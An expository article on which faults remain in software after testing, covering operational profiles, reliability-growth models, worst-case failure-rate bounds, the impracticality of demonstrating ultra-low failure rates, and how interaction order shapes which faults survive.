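# Which failures remain in software and AI systems after extensive testing

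## Faults, failures and the effect of testing

Software testing means running a program on selected inputs and comparing the results with the program's requirements. Developers test to find mistakes they can correct and to judge whether a program is good enough to release. They can rarely finish either job, because any non-trivial program has many orders of magnitude more possible inputs than anyone could run (Musa and Ackerman, 1989, *Quantifying Software Validation*). An input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit among thousands. Most programs of any size therefore go into use with undiscovered mistakes.

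Testing finds some kinds of mistakes sooner than others, so the mistakes left in a program after a long period of testing and repair are a different mixture from the ones it started with. Engineers have built mathematical models of this process since the early 1970s, when the field of software reliability began. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later studied the related question of how many separate conditions must combine before a program fails. Both lines of work developed around software that people write line by line. Developers also test and repair neural networks and other AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, but how far the older reasoning applies to them is much less settled.

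### Fault and failure

A failure is an event in which the system's observable behaviour departs from its requirements on a particular input or run. A wrong answer is a failure, and so is a slow one if the requirements set a time limit. A fault is a defect in the system that causes a failure when certain conditions occur. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none if those conditions never occur. A residual fault is one that remains after a given amount of testing and repair.

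In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place the error, a wrong state inside the system, between the fault and the failure. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and they stress that many errors never reach the outside. A program might compute a wrong subtotal and then overwrite it before printing anything. A tester who looks only at the printout could run the faulty line repeatedly and see nothing wrong.

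In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997) object to the term "fault" because programmers identify a fault only by the change that cures it, and countless different changes would cure the same failures. If a programmer forgot to handle some case, colleagues may reasonably disagree about where the missing code belongs. Two changes that both cure the failures a tester saw may also affect the rest of the program differently. Frankl and colleagues instead use the term "failure region" for a set of failing inputs where some change to the program cures exactly those failures and causes no new ones. Faults and failure regions can be counted in the same way, because each has a set of inputs that trigger it, but the objection matters more when nobody can identify a faulty line of code.

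### Why the failure rate depends on use

A program is deterministic, at least in the sense that if it fails on a given input, in a given internal state and with given timing, it will fail under those conditions every time until somebody repairs it. Its failures can still be described by a probability because, as Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, the sequence of inputs is uncertain. Nobody knows exactly which inputs will come next or where the undiscovered faults are, so the failures look random from outside.

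The failure rate is the expected number of failures per test, run or hour of use. To calculate it one needs the operational profile, which gives the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, write the failure rate of a single fault as a sum:

λ = the sum of P(j) over every input j that triggers the fault

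Here P(j) is the probability that input j occurs in one unit of time. The inputs included in the sum depend on the code, and their weights depend on how often users enter them. A fault with a million triggering inputs has a failure rate of zero if nobody ever enters them, while a fault with only one has a high rate if that input is the default.

Musa and Ackerman describe how Hewlett-Packard engineers tested the built-in software of a new computer terminal by using it much harder than a customer would and trying to make it fail. The failure rate at the end of testing was nearly 48,000 times the rate the company later estimated for terminals in customers' hands. Some of that gap probably arises because the company counted each software revision in the field as one failure, which would leave out any failure that a customer put up with. Still, applying the same ratio to a second terminal gave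 a prediction of 1.41 percent failures per year, close to the observed 1.58 percent.

A program can also become less reliable when its users change, even if its code stays the same. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) analyzes a toy program with a common opening section and two branches, each ten lines long. During testing, 99 percent of runs take the first branch and 1 percent take the second. In later use the runs split evenly, so the second branch, with any faults that testing missed there, runs fifty times as often. Averaged over the three sections, the upper limit on the program's failure probability rises about 17-fold. If the tests split evenly and later use is lopsided, the limit does not change. These results are calculated on the assumptions that faults are equally likely in every line and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how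 often its section runs. Bishop also shows field data from a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, which he thinks might mark the move from field trials to full operation.

The chance of failure can depend on the order of inputs as well as their frequency. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs that trigger a fault can form one connected region, which Bishop calls a "blob defect". In a control system, each sensor reading tends to be close to the one before, so readings far from the blob will stay outside it for a while, and readings near its edge may soon enter it. The chance of failure therefore varies from moment to moment even if the long-run frequencies of the inputs stay fixed.

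### The test-and-fix loop

In its simplest form, testing with repair goes round the following loop.

1. The tester draws an input, at random, with the probabilities of the operational profile.
2. The program runs on it, and the tester compares the result with the requirement.
3. If the result is right, the tester goes back to the first step. If it is wrong, a failure has occurred and a programmer looks for the fault behind it.
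4. The programmer changes the program so that the failure no longer happens.
5. Testing goes on with a new input, until the time runs out or the failure rate looks low enough.

The tester has to know the right answer to notice a wrong one. The programmer has to find the cause and remove all of it without breaking anything else. The basic models assume that every step succeeds, and the arithmetic here does the same.

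If a fault causes a failure on a fraction q of runs, a single test misses it with probability 1 − q, and T independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^T. A fault that causes a failure once in 100 runs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 tests, while one that causes a failure once in 100,000 runs has a 99% chance. Testers find and fix the frequent faults first, even without choosing to, because those faults cause more failures and a fault is repaired only after it has caused one.

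Musa and Ackerman report that faults in the heavily used parts of AT&T's switching software tended to be fixed first, so early repairs improved reliability more than later ones.

### Which faults remain, and which cause the next failures

It is tempting to conclude that after long testing the rarest faults are the ones to worry about. They are the likeliest to be there. But a fault that almost never causes a failure adds very little to the failure rate, and the fault behind the next failure is often a different one. Take a program with four faults that never trigger on the same input, and put it through 1,000 tests drawn from the operational profile:

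| How often the fault strikes | Failures per million runs before testing | Chance that the fault survives | Expected failures per million runs after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.4 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 10 | 99% | 10 |

The last column multiplies a fault's original contribution by its chance of surviving testing. The most frequent fault caused nine out of ten failures before testing but is almost certainly gone afterwards. The next failure is now most likely to come from the fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 runs, although that fault is probably gone too. If it remains, it causes more failures than the two rarer faults combined.

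In Bishop and Bloomfield's general result, a fault with failure rate λ remains after a time t of testing and use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). As λ increases from zero, this contribution rises because the fault causes failures more often, then falls because the fault is less likely to have survived. It peaks at λ = 1/t. After 1,000 hours, for example, the faults that individually contribute most are those that cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours.

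The qualification "one for one" matters because there may be many more faults at one rate than at another. If the program in the table had a thousand faults of the rarest kind instead of one, they would cause about 9,900 failures per million runs, far more than all the other faults combined. Predicting where the next failure will come from requires knowing how many faults there are at each rate and how likely each fault is to survive testing.

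Most testers do not draw their inputs from the operational profile. They choose extreme values, odd combinations and inputs that reach untested parts of the code. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing, as opposed to operational testing, and point out that it separates two numbers that the loop above treats as one. A fault's detection rate d is the chance that one test hits it, which depends on how testers choose inputs. Its failure rate q is the chance that one run in actual use hits it, which depends on how people use the software. After T tests, the fault's expected contribution to the software's failure rate is q(1 − d)^T.

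A testing method can be much better at producing failures and still leave a less reliable program. For example, an online shop's software might have one fault that causes failures on orders with a negative quantity and another that causes failures on refunds to expired cards. Testers try a negative quantity in one of every 20 tests, but customers enter one only once in a million runs. Refunds to expired cards come up once in 1,000 runs in real use and once in 10,000 tests. If the testers fix every fault they find, then after 500 debug tests they have almost certainly fixed one, but the shop can still expect about 950 failures per million runs. With 500 tests drawn from real use, they would have only a 39 percent chance of finding any fault, but the shop could expect about 610 failures per million runs. Frankl and colleagues construct a more general case of the same kind.

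In their analysis, debug testing is the better method if it triggers every fault more often than ordinary use does. When a program is already so reliable that its remaining faults hardly ever cause failures, only tests designed to find those faults have a realistic chance of finding any.

### Faults that need several conditions

A fault may survive testing because it is rarely triggered in use, or because triggering it requires a particular combination of values. A factor is an input, setting or circumstance whose value can affect whether the system fails, such as the age of an electrode, a dose or the state of a battery. The interaction order of a fault is the smallest number of factors whose values must occur together to trigger it. A fault of order two is called a two-way fault, and so on.

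The standard examples come from medical devices that manufacturers recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. Wallace and Kuhn reviewed the reports on these devices in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*. One device displayed an error message instead of an equipment alert when its electrodes were old. This is a one-way fault, because any test with old electrodes would have exposed it, whatever the other settings. Another device let its operator set the upper carbon dioxide alarm beyond the permitted limit without any warning. Testing a single value over the limit would have revealed this fault.

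A recalled ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the total flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testers could have tried every altitude setting with a normal flow, and every flow rate at an altitude other than 0, and still missed the fault, because the failure occurs only when a test combines the two conditions.

In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn sketches how such a fault might look in code. The program checks whether the altitude adjustment equals 0 and, if it does, whether the volume is below 2.2. The faulty instructions run only when both conditions hold, as in a test with an altitude adjustment of 0 and a volume of 1. The sketch is an illustration, because Wallace and Kuhn had only the recall descriptions to work from and no access to the manufacturers.

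Some faults cause a failure only when several conditions hold at once. One recalled pump could fail under a combination of four conditions: it had given a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, nobody had changed its time setting and the battery was charged. Such cases are uncommon according to the interaction rule, the empirical claim that most software failures depend on one or two conditions and almost none on more than six. The number of conditions recorded for each failure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from manufacturers' short descriptions. A ventilator that reportedly "could" fail under two conditions may also have needed a third that nobody noticed.

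A fault's interaction order depends only on the code, but its failure rate also depends on the users. A mountain clinic that never sets the altitude adjustment to 0 will never see this ventilator failure, while a sea-level ward that treats small infants at low flow rates might see it every week. Even a one-way fault will survive any testing either clinic is willing to do if the single value that triggers it turns up only once in a decade.

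### Systems that learn from data

A learned system, such as a neural network, is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its developers write code, but that code mostly describes how to multiply and add a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by the training process. The code has no line like Kuhn's nested check on altitude and volume, where a programmer could find the fault and correct it. Developers usually repair the system by training it further on examples of what it got wrong.

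The terms "failure", "failure rate" and "operational profile" still apply to such a system, since they concern only inputs and results. "Fault" fits less well. The term "failure region", from Frankl and colleagues, fits better than "fault" because it starts from the inputs on which a system fails and does not require a mistake at a particular place in the code.

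## Reliability-growth models and the failure rate that testing leaves

A reliability-growth model is a formula for how a program's failure rate falls as people test the program and repair the faults they find. Engineers fit the formula to the times of past failures, then extend the curve to estimate how reliable the program is now or how much longer they must test to reach a target. Future failures depend on faults that nobody has found yet, and the times of past failures don't show how often those faults will cause failures, so every model needs an assumption about that rate.

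### Models in which every fault is alike

Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, dates the first model designed for software to 1972. Jelinski and Moranda developed it, as did Shooman independently. In the Jelinski-Moranda model a program starts with N faults, each with the same failure rate φ. The program as a whole starts with a failure rate of Nφ, and every repair lowers it by φ. While testers are waiting for failure number i, the failure rate is:

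φ × (N − i + 1)

The average wait for the next failure is one divided by the current failure rate. Suppose a program has ten faults, each causes a failure once in 1,000 hours on average, and each is fixed as soon as it causes one. The first failure comes after 100 hours on average, because any of the ten faults can cause it. The second takes another 111 hours, and the tenth comes 1,000 hours after the ninth. Finding all ten takes about 2,900 hours. The failure rate drops by the same amount with each fix, but the average time between fixes keeps growing.

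Goel and Okumoto replaced the staircase with a smooth curve in 1979. Their formulas for the expected number of failures by time t, and for the failure rate at time t, are:

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

λ(t) = Nφe^(−φt)

N is now the number of failures testers would expect to see if they tested forever. Lyu considers the two models indistinguishable for practical purposes. With the ten faults of the example, the smooth curve gives 6.3 failures in the first 1,000 hours, and the failure rate falls from one per 100 hours to one per 272 hours. After 10,000 hours, the rate would be one per 2.2 million hours.

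Both models, like nearly all their successors, make three assumptions. Independent removal means removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. A stable profile means inputs have the same probabilities in later use as in testing. Perfect repair means somebody notices a fault the first time it causes a failure and removes it without adding another. All three assumptions can be wrong in practice, most obviously when a hurried repair adds a new fault.

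In addition to these three assumptions, the models assume that all faults have the same failure rate. This makes the models convenient, because an engineer has to estimate only N and φ, but even these two can be hard to estimate. Lyu describes work by several researchers who found that the estimate of N is sometimes almost equal to the number of failures already seen, as if hardly any were left, and sometimes infinite.

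Lyu also explains why the exponential curve often fits reasonably well even if the faults have different failure rates. For any set of rates, the expected number of failures can be expanded around the average rate. The first term of the expansion is the Goel-Okumoto curve, and the next term is proportional to the variance of the rates. The curve is therefore a good approximation if the rates are similar, and its accuracy over a long period of testing depends on how similar they are.

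### How much failure rates differ between faults

An ordinary record of testing is poor evidence of how often individual faults cause failures. A programmer repairs each fault after it causes a failure, so the record contains only one waiting time per fault. Lyu cites a result by Douglas Miller that a single record of this kind cannot distinguish between different assumptions about how the faults' failure rates vary. Measuring those rates requires putting the faults back and testing the program again.

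Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing did this for NASA. In *Software reliability* (1982), they concluded that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely enough to invalidate many of the popular models of the time. They also found that the times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, which supports the usual formula for a fault's chance of surviving.

That study used six programs. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) describes a second round with more programs and more experienced programmers. Each programmer wrote a new program to the same specification as an older program with a long record of use. The experimenters ran both programs on randomly generated inputs and counted each disagreement as a failure. After each failure, they corrected the error that caused it and continued until they reached a limit on the number of inputs or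 met an error that was too costly to fix. Then they restored the new program to its original state, with all its errors, and started again with new random inputs. They did this 50 times for each new program.

They estimated an error's failure rate by dividing the number of runs in which it appeared by the number of executions during which it was present and could have appeared. They use "error" for what other authors call a fault.

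One of the programs carried out geometrical calculations for earth satellites. A programmer with over 20 years of experience had written it in assembly language, and the tests exposed 15 errors. The most frequent error caused a failure in 47 percent of executions, and the three rarest each caused one about once in 250,000 executions, so the rates differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The lowest rates are rough estimates because each of the three errors appeared in only one of the 50 runs. Among the errors that appeared in at least half of the runs, the rates still differ by a factor of almost 2,800.

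Seven corrections reduced the program's failure rate from 70 percent of executions to about 0.03 percent. If the 15 errors had all had the same rate, more than half of the original failure rate would have remained. Nagel and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of errors corrected and got close to a straight line for most programs in both studies. So each correction tended to divide the failure rate by a similar factor, while in the Jelinski-Moranda model each correction subtracts the same amount.

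These were small programs, each written by one programmer, and the experiment started as soon as a program compiled and passed a few fixed tests. A fault that causes a failure in half of all executions would not last long in a commercial project, so the range is probably narrower at the frequent end in software close to release. The experiment may understate the range at the rare end because it could not measure errors that never appeared. The variation also differed between programs. In a missile-tracking program by the same programmer, three of the four known errors had rates within a factor of four of each other, and the fourth was nearly 80 times rarer.

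The experimenters also reran two of the earlier satellite programs on a different distribution of inputs, with more locations near the equator. In one program, an error that had caused a failure about once in 97 executions caused none in about 6,400 executions. Other errors caused failures more often, and the program's overall failure rate after a given number of corrections changed much less than the rates of some individual errors did.

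Few software experiments have had as much follow-up as this one. Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) lists three replications, the second by Janet Dunham and John Pierce and the third by Dunham and Lauterbach. *An experiment in software reliability*, a NASA study of radar-tracking programs, reports results that agree with the original ones. Individual faults had significantly different rates, and the logarithmic plot was approximately a straight line.

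Industry data provide similar evidence. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) draws on several older projects in the communication networks department of Siemens. When the faults in those projects are ranked from most to least frequent, each has a failure rate that is roughly a fixed fraction of the one before it. The paper builds the Fischer-Wagner model on this pattern and compares its predictions with those of four established models, using three American defence data sets and two from Siemens. The new model performed steadily across the projects, although at least one established model did better on each. The Littlewood-Verrall model, the most accurate of the four, was so far off on one Siemens project that the comparison leaves that result out.

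In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM studied the same unevenness from the customers' point of view. He asked when they should install a fix for a fault that had not yet caused them trouble, a practice known as preventive service. The fix could contain a design error that caused new problems, and its benefit depended on how many problems the old fault would have caused. Adams modelled these problems as random events in execution time, with a distribution of rates across faults.

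He found that most of the benefit of preventive service came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which showed up early in the product's life. For most of the faults found after some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to install the fix only if the problem occurred. For example, if a fault causes a problem once in 600 months on average, a customer who runs the software for five years has less than a 10 percent chance of encountering it, and may reasonably prefer that to the risk of a bad fix.

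### The failure rate of a program with unequal faults

If faults have different rates, the program's expected failure rate follows from the survival formula. Call the rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λ_N. Under the three assumptions, fault i is still present after a time t with probability e^(−λᵢt). If it is present it adds λᵢ to the program's failure rate, and otherwise it adds nothing, so on average it adds λᵢe^(−λᵢt). The total is:

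λ(t) = λ₁e^(−λ₁t) + λ₂e^(−λ₂t) + … + λ_N e^(−λ_N t)

If every rate equals φ, this reduces to the Goel-Okumoto formula, and the failure rate falls by the same percentage in every hour of testing. If the rates differ, the percentage shrinks as testing continues. At any moment it equals an average of the individual faults' rates, weighted by how much each fault is still expected to contribute to the failure rate. Testing removes the frequent faults first, so this average moves towards the rates of the rare ones.

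The table below shows how much this matters, using the failure rates that Nagel and colleagues measured for 15 faults in the satellite program. It gives the expected number of failures per million executions after different amounts of testing. The right-hand column uses the measured rates, and the middle column assumes 15 identical faults with the same combined failure rate at the start.

| Executions of testing and repair | 15 identical faults | 15 faults with the measured rates |
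|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 910 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 130 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 17 |

An engineer who assumed that all faults were identical would stop after 1,000 executions, believing the program was perfect. At the measured rates, the program would still fail about once in 1,100 executions. Each further tenfold increase in testing divides the failure rate by about seven. The failure rate in the last row is probably too low, because the program may have contained other errors too rare to appear in the experiment.

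*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) shows that if inputs arrive at random from a stable profile and every repair is perfect, the failure rate must decrease, the decrease must slow down, and all the higher derivatives must continue to alternate in sign. Such a curve is called completely monotone, and virtually any completely monotone curve could be the failure rate of some program. Miller therefore sees no justification for relying on a single family of formulas. Sofer and Miller instead find the curve closest to the data whose derivatives have the right alternating signs up to some order, then calculate the highest and lowest ways of extending it.

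Littlewood took a different approach in 1981 and treated the rate of each fault as a random draw from a gamma distribution. This distribution has a shape parameter α and a scale parameter β, and its average is αβ. A small α means that a few faults have high rates and a great many have tiny ones. A very large α means that all the rates are almost the same. To find the expected failure rate of the program, one multiplies λe^(−λt) by the gamma density and by N, and integrates over all possible rates. The result is:

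λ(t) = Nαβ / (1 + βt)^(α+1)

In Littlewood's model, the expected failure rate is the product of the expected number of remaining faults, N/(1 + βt)^α, and their average rate, αβ/(1 + βt). Testing reduces only the number of faults in the Jelinski-Moranda model, but in Littlewood's model it also reduces their average rate, because a fault that has survived a long period of testing is probably one that rarely causes a failure.

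For example, a program with 100 faults, an α of 1 and an average of one failure per fault every 100 hours would start by failing once per hour. After 900 hours of testing, ten faults would be left, with an average rate of one failure per 1,000 hours each. The program would then fail once every 100 hours, a hundredth of its initial rate, because it would have a tenth as many faults and each would cause failures a tenth as often on average. The next hundredfold reduction would take another 9,000 hours. If all the faults had the same rate, each hundredfold reduction would take about 460 hours.

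Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model of 1984 describes even slower improvement. It has these formulas for the expected number of failures and the failure rate, where γ and β are constants to estimate from the data:

m(t) = γ ln(1 + βt)

λ(t) = γβ / (1 + βt)

The logarithmic Poisson model follows from the gamma result when α shrinks towards zero and the number of faults N grows, with Nα fixed at γ. After long testing the failure rate is close to γ/t, so testers have to double the total testing time to halve it. The model can also be written as λ = γβe^(−m/γ), which means that each failure found and repaired lowers the failure rate by the same percentage on average. This produces the straight line that Nagel and Skrivan saw on their logarithmic plots.

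The logarithm has no upper limit, so in this model a program would keep producing new failures forever, which is impossible with a finite number of faults and perfect repair. The model can still be a good approximation if there is a long tail of increasingly rare faults. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* justifies the infinite number of faults in its own model on the grounds that repairs can introduce new ones.

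Bishop and Bloomfield derive the same γ/t behaviour by assuming that faults are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of rates. If there are k faults between any rate and e times that rate, adding up the contributions of all faults gives a failure rate of k/t. At time t, a band of faults with rates around 1/t causes most of the failures. As testing continues, this band moves down the scale but always contains about the same number of faults.

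The gamma distribution is popular because it is flexible and makes the integral easy, but other distributions, such as the log-normal, are also plausible. The choice of distribution matters most for predictions far into the future. In a comparison that Miller includes, Keiller and Miller fitted six growth curves to the early part of 20 sets of failure data and predicted how many failures the rest would contain. They also tried eight rules for choosing between the curves. They could not strongly recommend any of them, though many gave useful predictions for programs that needed only moderate reliability. They remark that nobody had proved that statistical fitting was better than drawing a curve by eye. Lyu notes that a model can predict well on one data set and badly on another, and describes the practice of running several models at once and trusting whichever has recently predicted best.

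### A limit that does not depend on the failure rates

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound avoids the choice of distribution altogether. A single fault's expected contribution, λe^(−λt), peaks at λ = 1/t, where its derivative (1 − λt)e^(−λt) is zero. Putting this value back into the formula gives the largest contribution that any one fault can make after a time t:

(1/t) × e^(−1) = 1/(et)

Here e is about 2.718. If there were N faults at the start, their combined expected contribution cannot be more than N times this maximum:

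λ(t) ≤ N/(et)

Someone who can estimate N, for example from the program's size and the usual number of faults per line of code, can calculate this limit without seeing any failures. The limit applies to an average over many possible programs and test histories. A single fault at the worst possible rate, 1/t, has a 37 percent chance of surviving and a 63 percent chance of being gone, which leaves a failure rate of zero. The average failure rate is therefore 1/(et). An unlucky program can be worse than the limit, though with many faults the result is usually close to the average.

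For the satellite program with 15 faults, the limit after 1,000 executions is about 5,500 failures per million, compared with 910 in the table. After 100,000 executions, the limit is 55, compared with 17. At all four points in the table, the limit is three to six times the failure rate calculated from the measured rates.

The limit is pessimistic because the failure rate reaches it only if all N faults have a rate of exactly 1/t. This can happen at one moment at most, since t keeps growing while the faults' rates stay the same. Identical faults can therefore be both the worst and the best case. They give the highest possible failure rate when t equals 1/λ, but soon afterwards nearly all of them are gone.

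Bishop and Bloomfield calculate the gap for faults whose failure rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the rates cover R powers of ten, the limit is about 2.3R/e times the true expected value, which is 4.2 times for five powers of ten. They conclude that the limit would be too high by less than a factor of ten for most realistic programs.

Bishop and Bloomfield express the amount of testing as an "effort factor", the testing time divided by the average time to the next failure after that testing. For a program with N faults, this factor is at most N/e. A program with 15 faults might therefore need up to about 5,500 hours of testing and repair to reach an average of 1,000 hours between failures. Littlewood and Strigini had seen a nearly identical ratio rise continually in real data. Bishop and Bloomfield reply that it must eventually stop rising if the number of faults is finite.

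Bishop and Bloomfield's best test of the formula uses programs from PODS, the Project on Diverse Software. PODS had produced three versions of a program. Testers ran them on the same inputs, and when the versions disagreed, they corrected the fault and continued. Bishop and Bloomfield treated the three versions as a single program with 31 distinct faults. The test inputs were random, with a known and stable distribution, so at least that assumption held.

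With N = 31, the average time to the next failure should be at least 0.088 times the testing already done. After 10,000 test cycles, for example, that is at least 877 cycles. Most of the observed times to failure were above this limit. Individual times can fall below it by chance because it applies to the average. One time fell far below it, which Bishop and Bloomfield knew was due to a faulty correction. The faulty correction had little effect on later reliability. A second set of tests, which used simulated operation of the plant, gave very similar results.

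PODS is good evidence that the formula describes test-and-repair under nearly ideal conditions. It is weaker evidence that the formula predicts well, because Bishop and Bloomfield knew the number of faults only after testing had found them. Comparing the three versions also cannot reveal a fault that makes them all give the same wrong answer, so there may have been more than 31 faults.

The field data are messier. For two systems from Musa's collection and the Tropico-R, a Brazilian-made teleswitch, they assumed that the true number of faults was about one and a half times the number known. In one of Musa's systems, the average time to failure varied widely and sometimes fell below the predicted minimum, which they attributed to changes in how people used or tested the system. The teleswitch's average time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, and later low values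 seemed to coincide with new installations.

A less pessimistic version combines the gamma distribution with a measurement of the initial failure rate. For the teleswitch, it started from an initial rate of about one failure per day and predicted later rates of about one per year to within a factor of three. However, the measured rate must be typical of later use, and the predictions become too optimistic if the use changes.

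### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

These formulas give feasible testing times for a program that may fail once a year, but discouragingly long ones for a program that must almost never fail. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) calculates how much testing and repair a program with N faults might need to meet a given target. A 90 percent chance of running for a year without failure takes up to 10N/e years, or 3.7 years for a program with one fault. A rate of one failure per billion hours takes up to 10⁹ × N/e hours, which is about 42,000 years with one fault and 420,000 years with ten.

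These are worst cases. A program may meet the target after much less testing, or before anyone tests it, if its faults are rare enough or it has none. But the testers cannot tell whether it does, because a program that fails once in a billion hours and one that fails once in a million will both probably get through 10,000 hours of tests without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993 with a calculation that does not depend on the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield summarize it. Suppose that someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and considers every value equally likely, and that the program then runs for a time T₀ without failing. High failure rates are now much less believable, since a program with a failure rate of λ would have had only an e^(−λT₀) chance of getting through. If one weights each rate by this chance and averages, the probability that the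 program survives for a further time t is:

R(t) = T₀ / (T₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours and about a 99.9 percent chance of getting through the next hour. To be confident that the chance of failure in the next hour is no more than one in a billion, testers would need to run it for about a billion hours, or some 114,000 years, without a failure.

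Butler and Finelli reached a similar figure by extrapolating reliability growth. By Bishop and Bloomfield's account, the testing time this required was roughly t divided by the acceptable probability of failure in time t. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in one hour, this is again a billion hours. The two results agree even though Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that nobody changes and that never fails during the test, while Butler and Finelli considered one that people repair during testing. In both cases the testing time needed is of the same order as the average time to failure that one wants to demonstrate.

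A better growth model would not help much. Miller warns that such models can handle only moderate levels of reliability. A fitted curve may flatten out and predict no more failures, but the data are too noisy to show whether the program has one fault left or none, which is what one would want to know about a safety-critical system.

Predictions can be more optimistic if there is good evidence other than testing that the program is free of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a small safety-related program that has a 90 percent chance of containing no fault and a 10 percent chance of containing one. If it has run for a time T without failing, its chance of running for another T without failing is at least 97.5 percent, compared with 50 percent under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. For a period a hundred times as long, the first figure is still about 90 percent, because a program with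 no faults never fails, while the second falls to about 1 percent.

The 97.5 percent figure assumes the worst possible fault for this case, one with an even chance of surviving the test and then an even chance of causing a failure in the second period. If a fault were certain to exist, the risk would be 25 percent. The chance of a fault is only one in ten, so the risk is 2.5 percent.

Even so, being 90 percent sure that a program has no faults is far from enough for the strictest targets. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, it cuts the worst-case testing time only tenfold, to about 4,200 years. Cutting it to four years would require being 99.99 percent sure before testing began, which only other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a thorough analysis of a very simple design, could justify. A single failure during the test would also invalidate the estimate, because it would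 prove that the program had at least one fault.

Testing many copies at once shortens the calendar time but not the total operating hours required. A thousand computers running continuously would need more than a century to accumulate a billion hours. A mass-produced device with a million copies in constant use would get there in six weeks, and if its maker hears about every failure, the record can support a claim about its reliability as those customers use it. By then, however, the customers have already taken the risk that testing was meant to rule out.

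## Why faults that need more conditions survive longer

Reliability-growth models take each fault's failure rate as given and do not explain why some faults cause failures thousands of times less often than others. One reason is that some faults cause a failure only when several conditions occur together. The recalled pump with the 31-day fault worked correctly whenever any of its four conditions was missing, so a test had to include all four to reveal the fault.

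### A failure rate for each interaction order

Suppose that each condition holds on a fraction p of runs, and that the conditions are independent, so one of them holding makes the others neither more nor less likely. Two particular conditions then hold together on p × p of runs. A fault of interaction order t needs t conditions, so its failure rate per run is:

q = p^t

Suppose a fault needs t conditions, each of which holds independently with probability p in a given test. The fault's chance of surviving T tests with the same distribution of inputs is (1 − p^t)^T. Here t no longer stands for time.

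If p is 0.1, a one-way fault causes a failure in one run in 10, a two-way fault in one run in 100, and a five-way fault in one run in 100,000. The table below shows the effect of testing with perfect repair on an invented program with 100 faults, most of which need only one or two conditions.

| Interaction order | Faults at the start | Faults left after 1,000 tests | Share of remaining failures | Faults left after 10,000 tests | Share of remaining failures |
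|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.001 | 0.3% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 91% | 0.0005 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 9% | 1.5 | 94% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.90 | 6% |

At the start, the faults have an average interaction order of 1.6. After 1,000 tests, about 8.3 faults remain, and their average order is 3.7. The average rises because the simple faults are gone. Three-way faults make up 44 percent of the remaining faults but cause 91 percent of the remaining failures. There are almost as many four-way faults, but each causes only a tenth as many failures as a three-way fault.

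At the start, an average run triggers about six faults, so nearly every run fails. After 1,000 tests, about one run in 250 fails, and after 10,000, about one in 6,400. About 2.4 faults remain at that point. They need 4.4 conditions on average, and nearly all failures come from the ones that need exactly four.

Setting p^t equal to 1/T, the rate at which a single fault contributes most after T tests, gives the interaction order of such faults:

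t = log T / log(1/p)

With p at 0.1, every tenfold increase in testing raises this order by one.

The result depends heavily on p. If each condition holds on only 1 percent of runs, about 38 of the 100 faults survive 1,000 tests, their average order is 2.6, and two-way faults cause 98 percent of the remaining failures. If each condition holds on half of all runs, even the five-way fault causes a failure once in 32 runs on average, and 1,000 tests remove nearly all the faults. No single value of p fits real software, because one condition may be a switch that is on and another an exact sensor reading.

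### How testing changes the mixture of orders

The starting mixture of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 was made up for the example. Researchers at NIST have tried to explain where the real mixture comes from and how it changes. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) outlines a model, and *A Model for T-Way Fault Profile Evolution during Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2017) is a longer follow-up.

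In their abstract, Kacker and Kuhn name two assumptions they consider empirically reasonable, one about how conditions are distributed over a program's branches (the points where it chooses between instructions) and one about the proportion of t-way combinations already tested. They report that the model closely reproduces the number of faults observed at each interaction order and includes the basic exponential growth model as a special case at each order. The abstract contains no equations and no measure of how close the fit is.

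A short calculation shows how an exponential curve can arise at each order, although it may differ from their own derivation. Suppose that a program starts with F faults of order t, that every factor has v equally likely values, and that one particular combination of t values triggers each fault. A random test then contains that combination with probability 1/v^t, so the expected number of t-way faults left after T tests is:

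F × (1 − 1/v^t)^T ≈ F × e^(−T/v^t)

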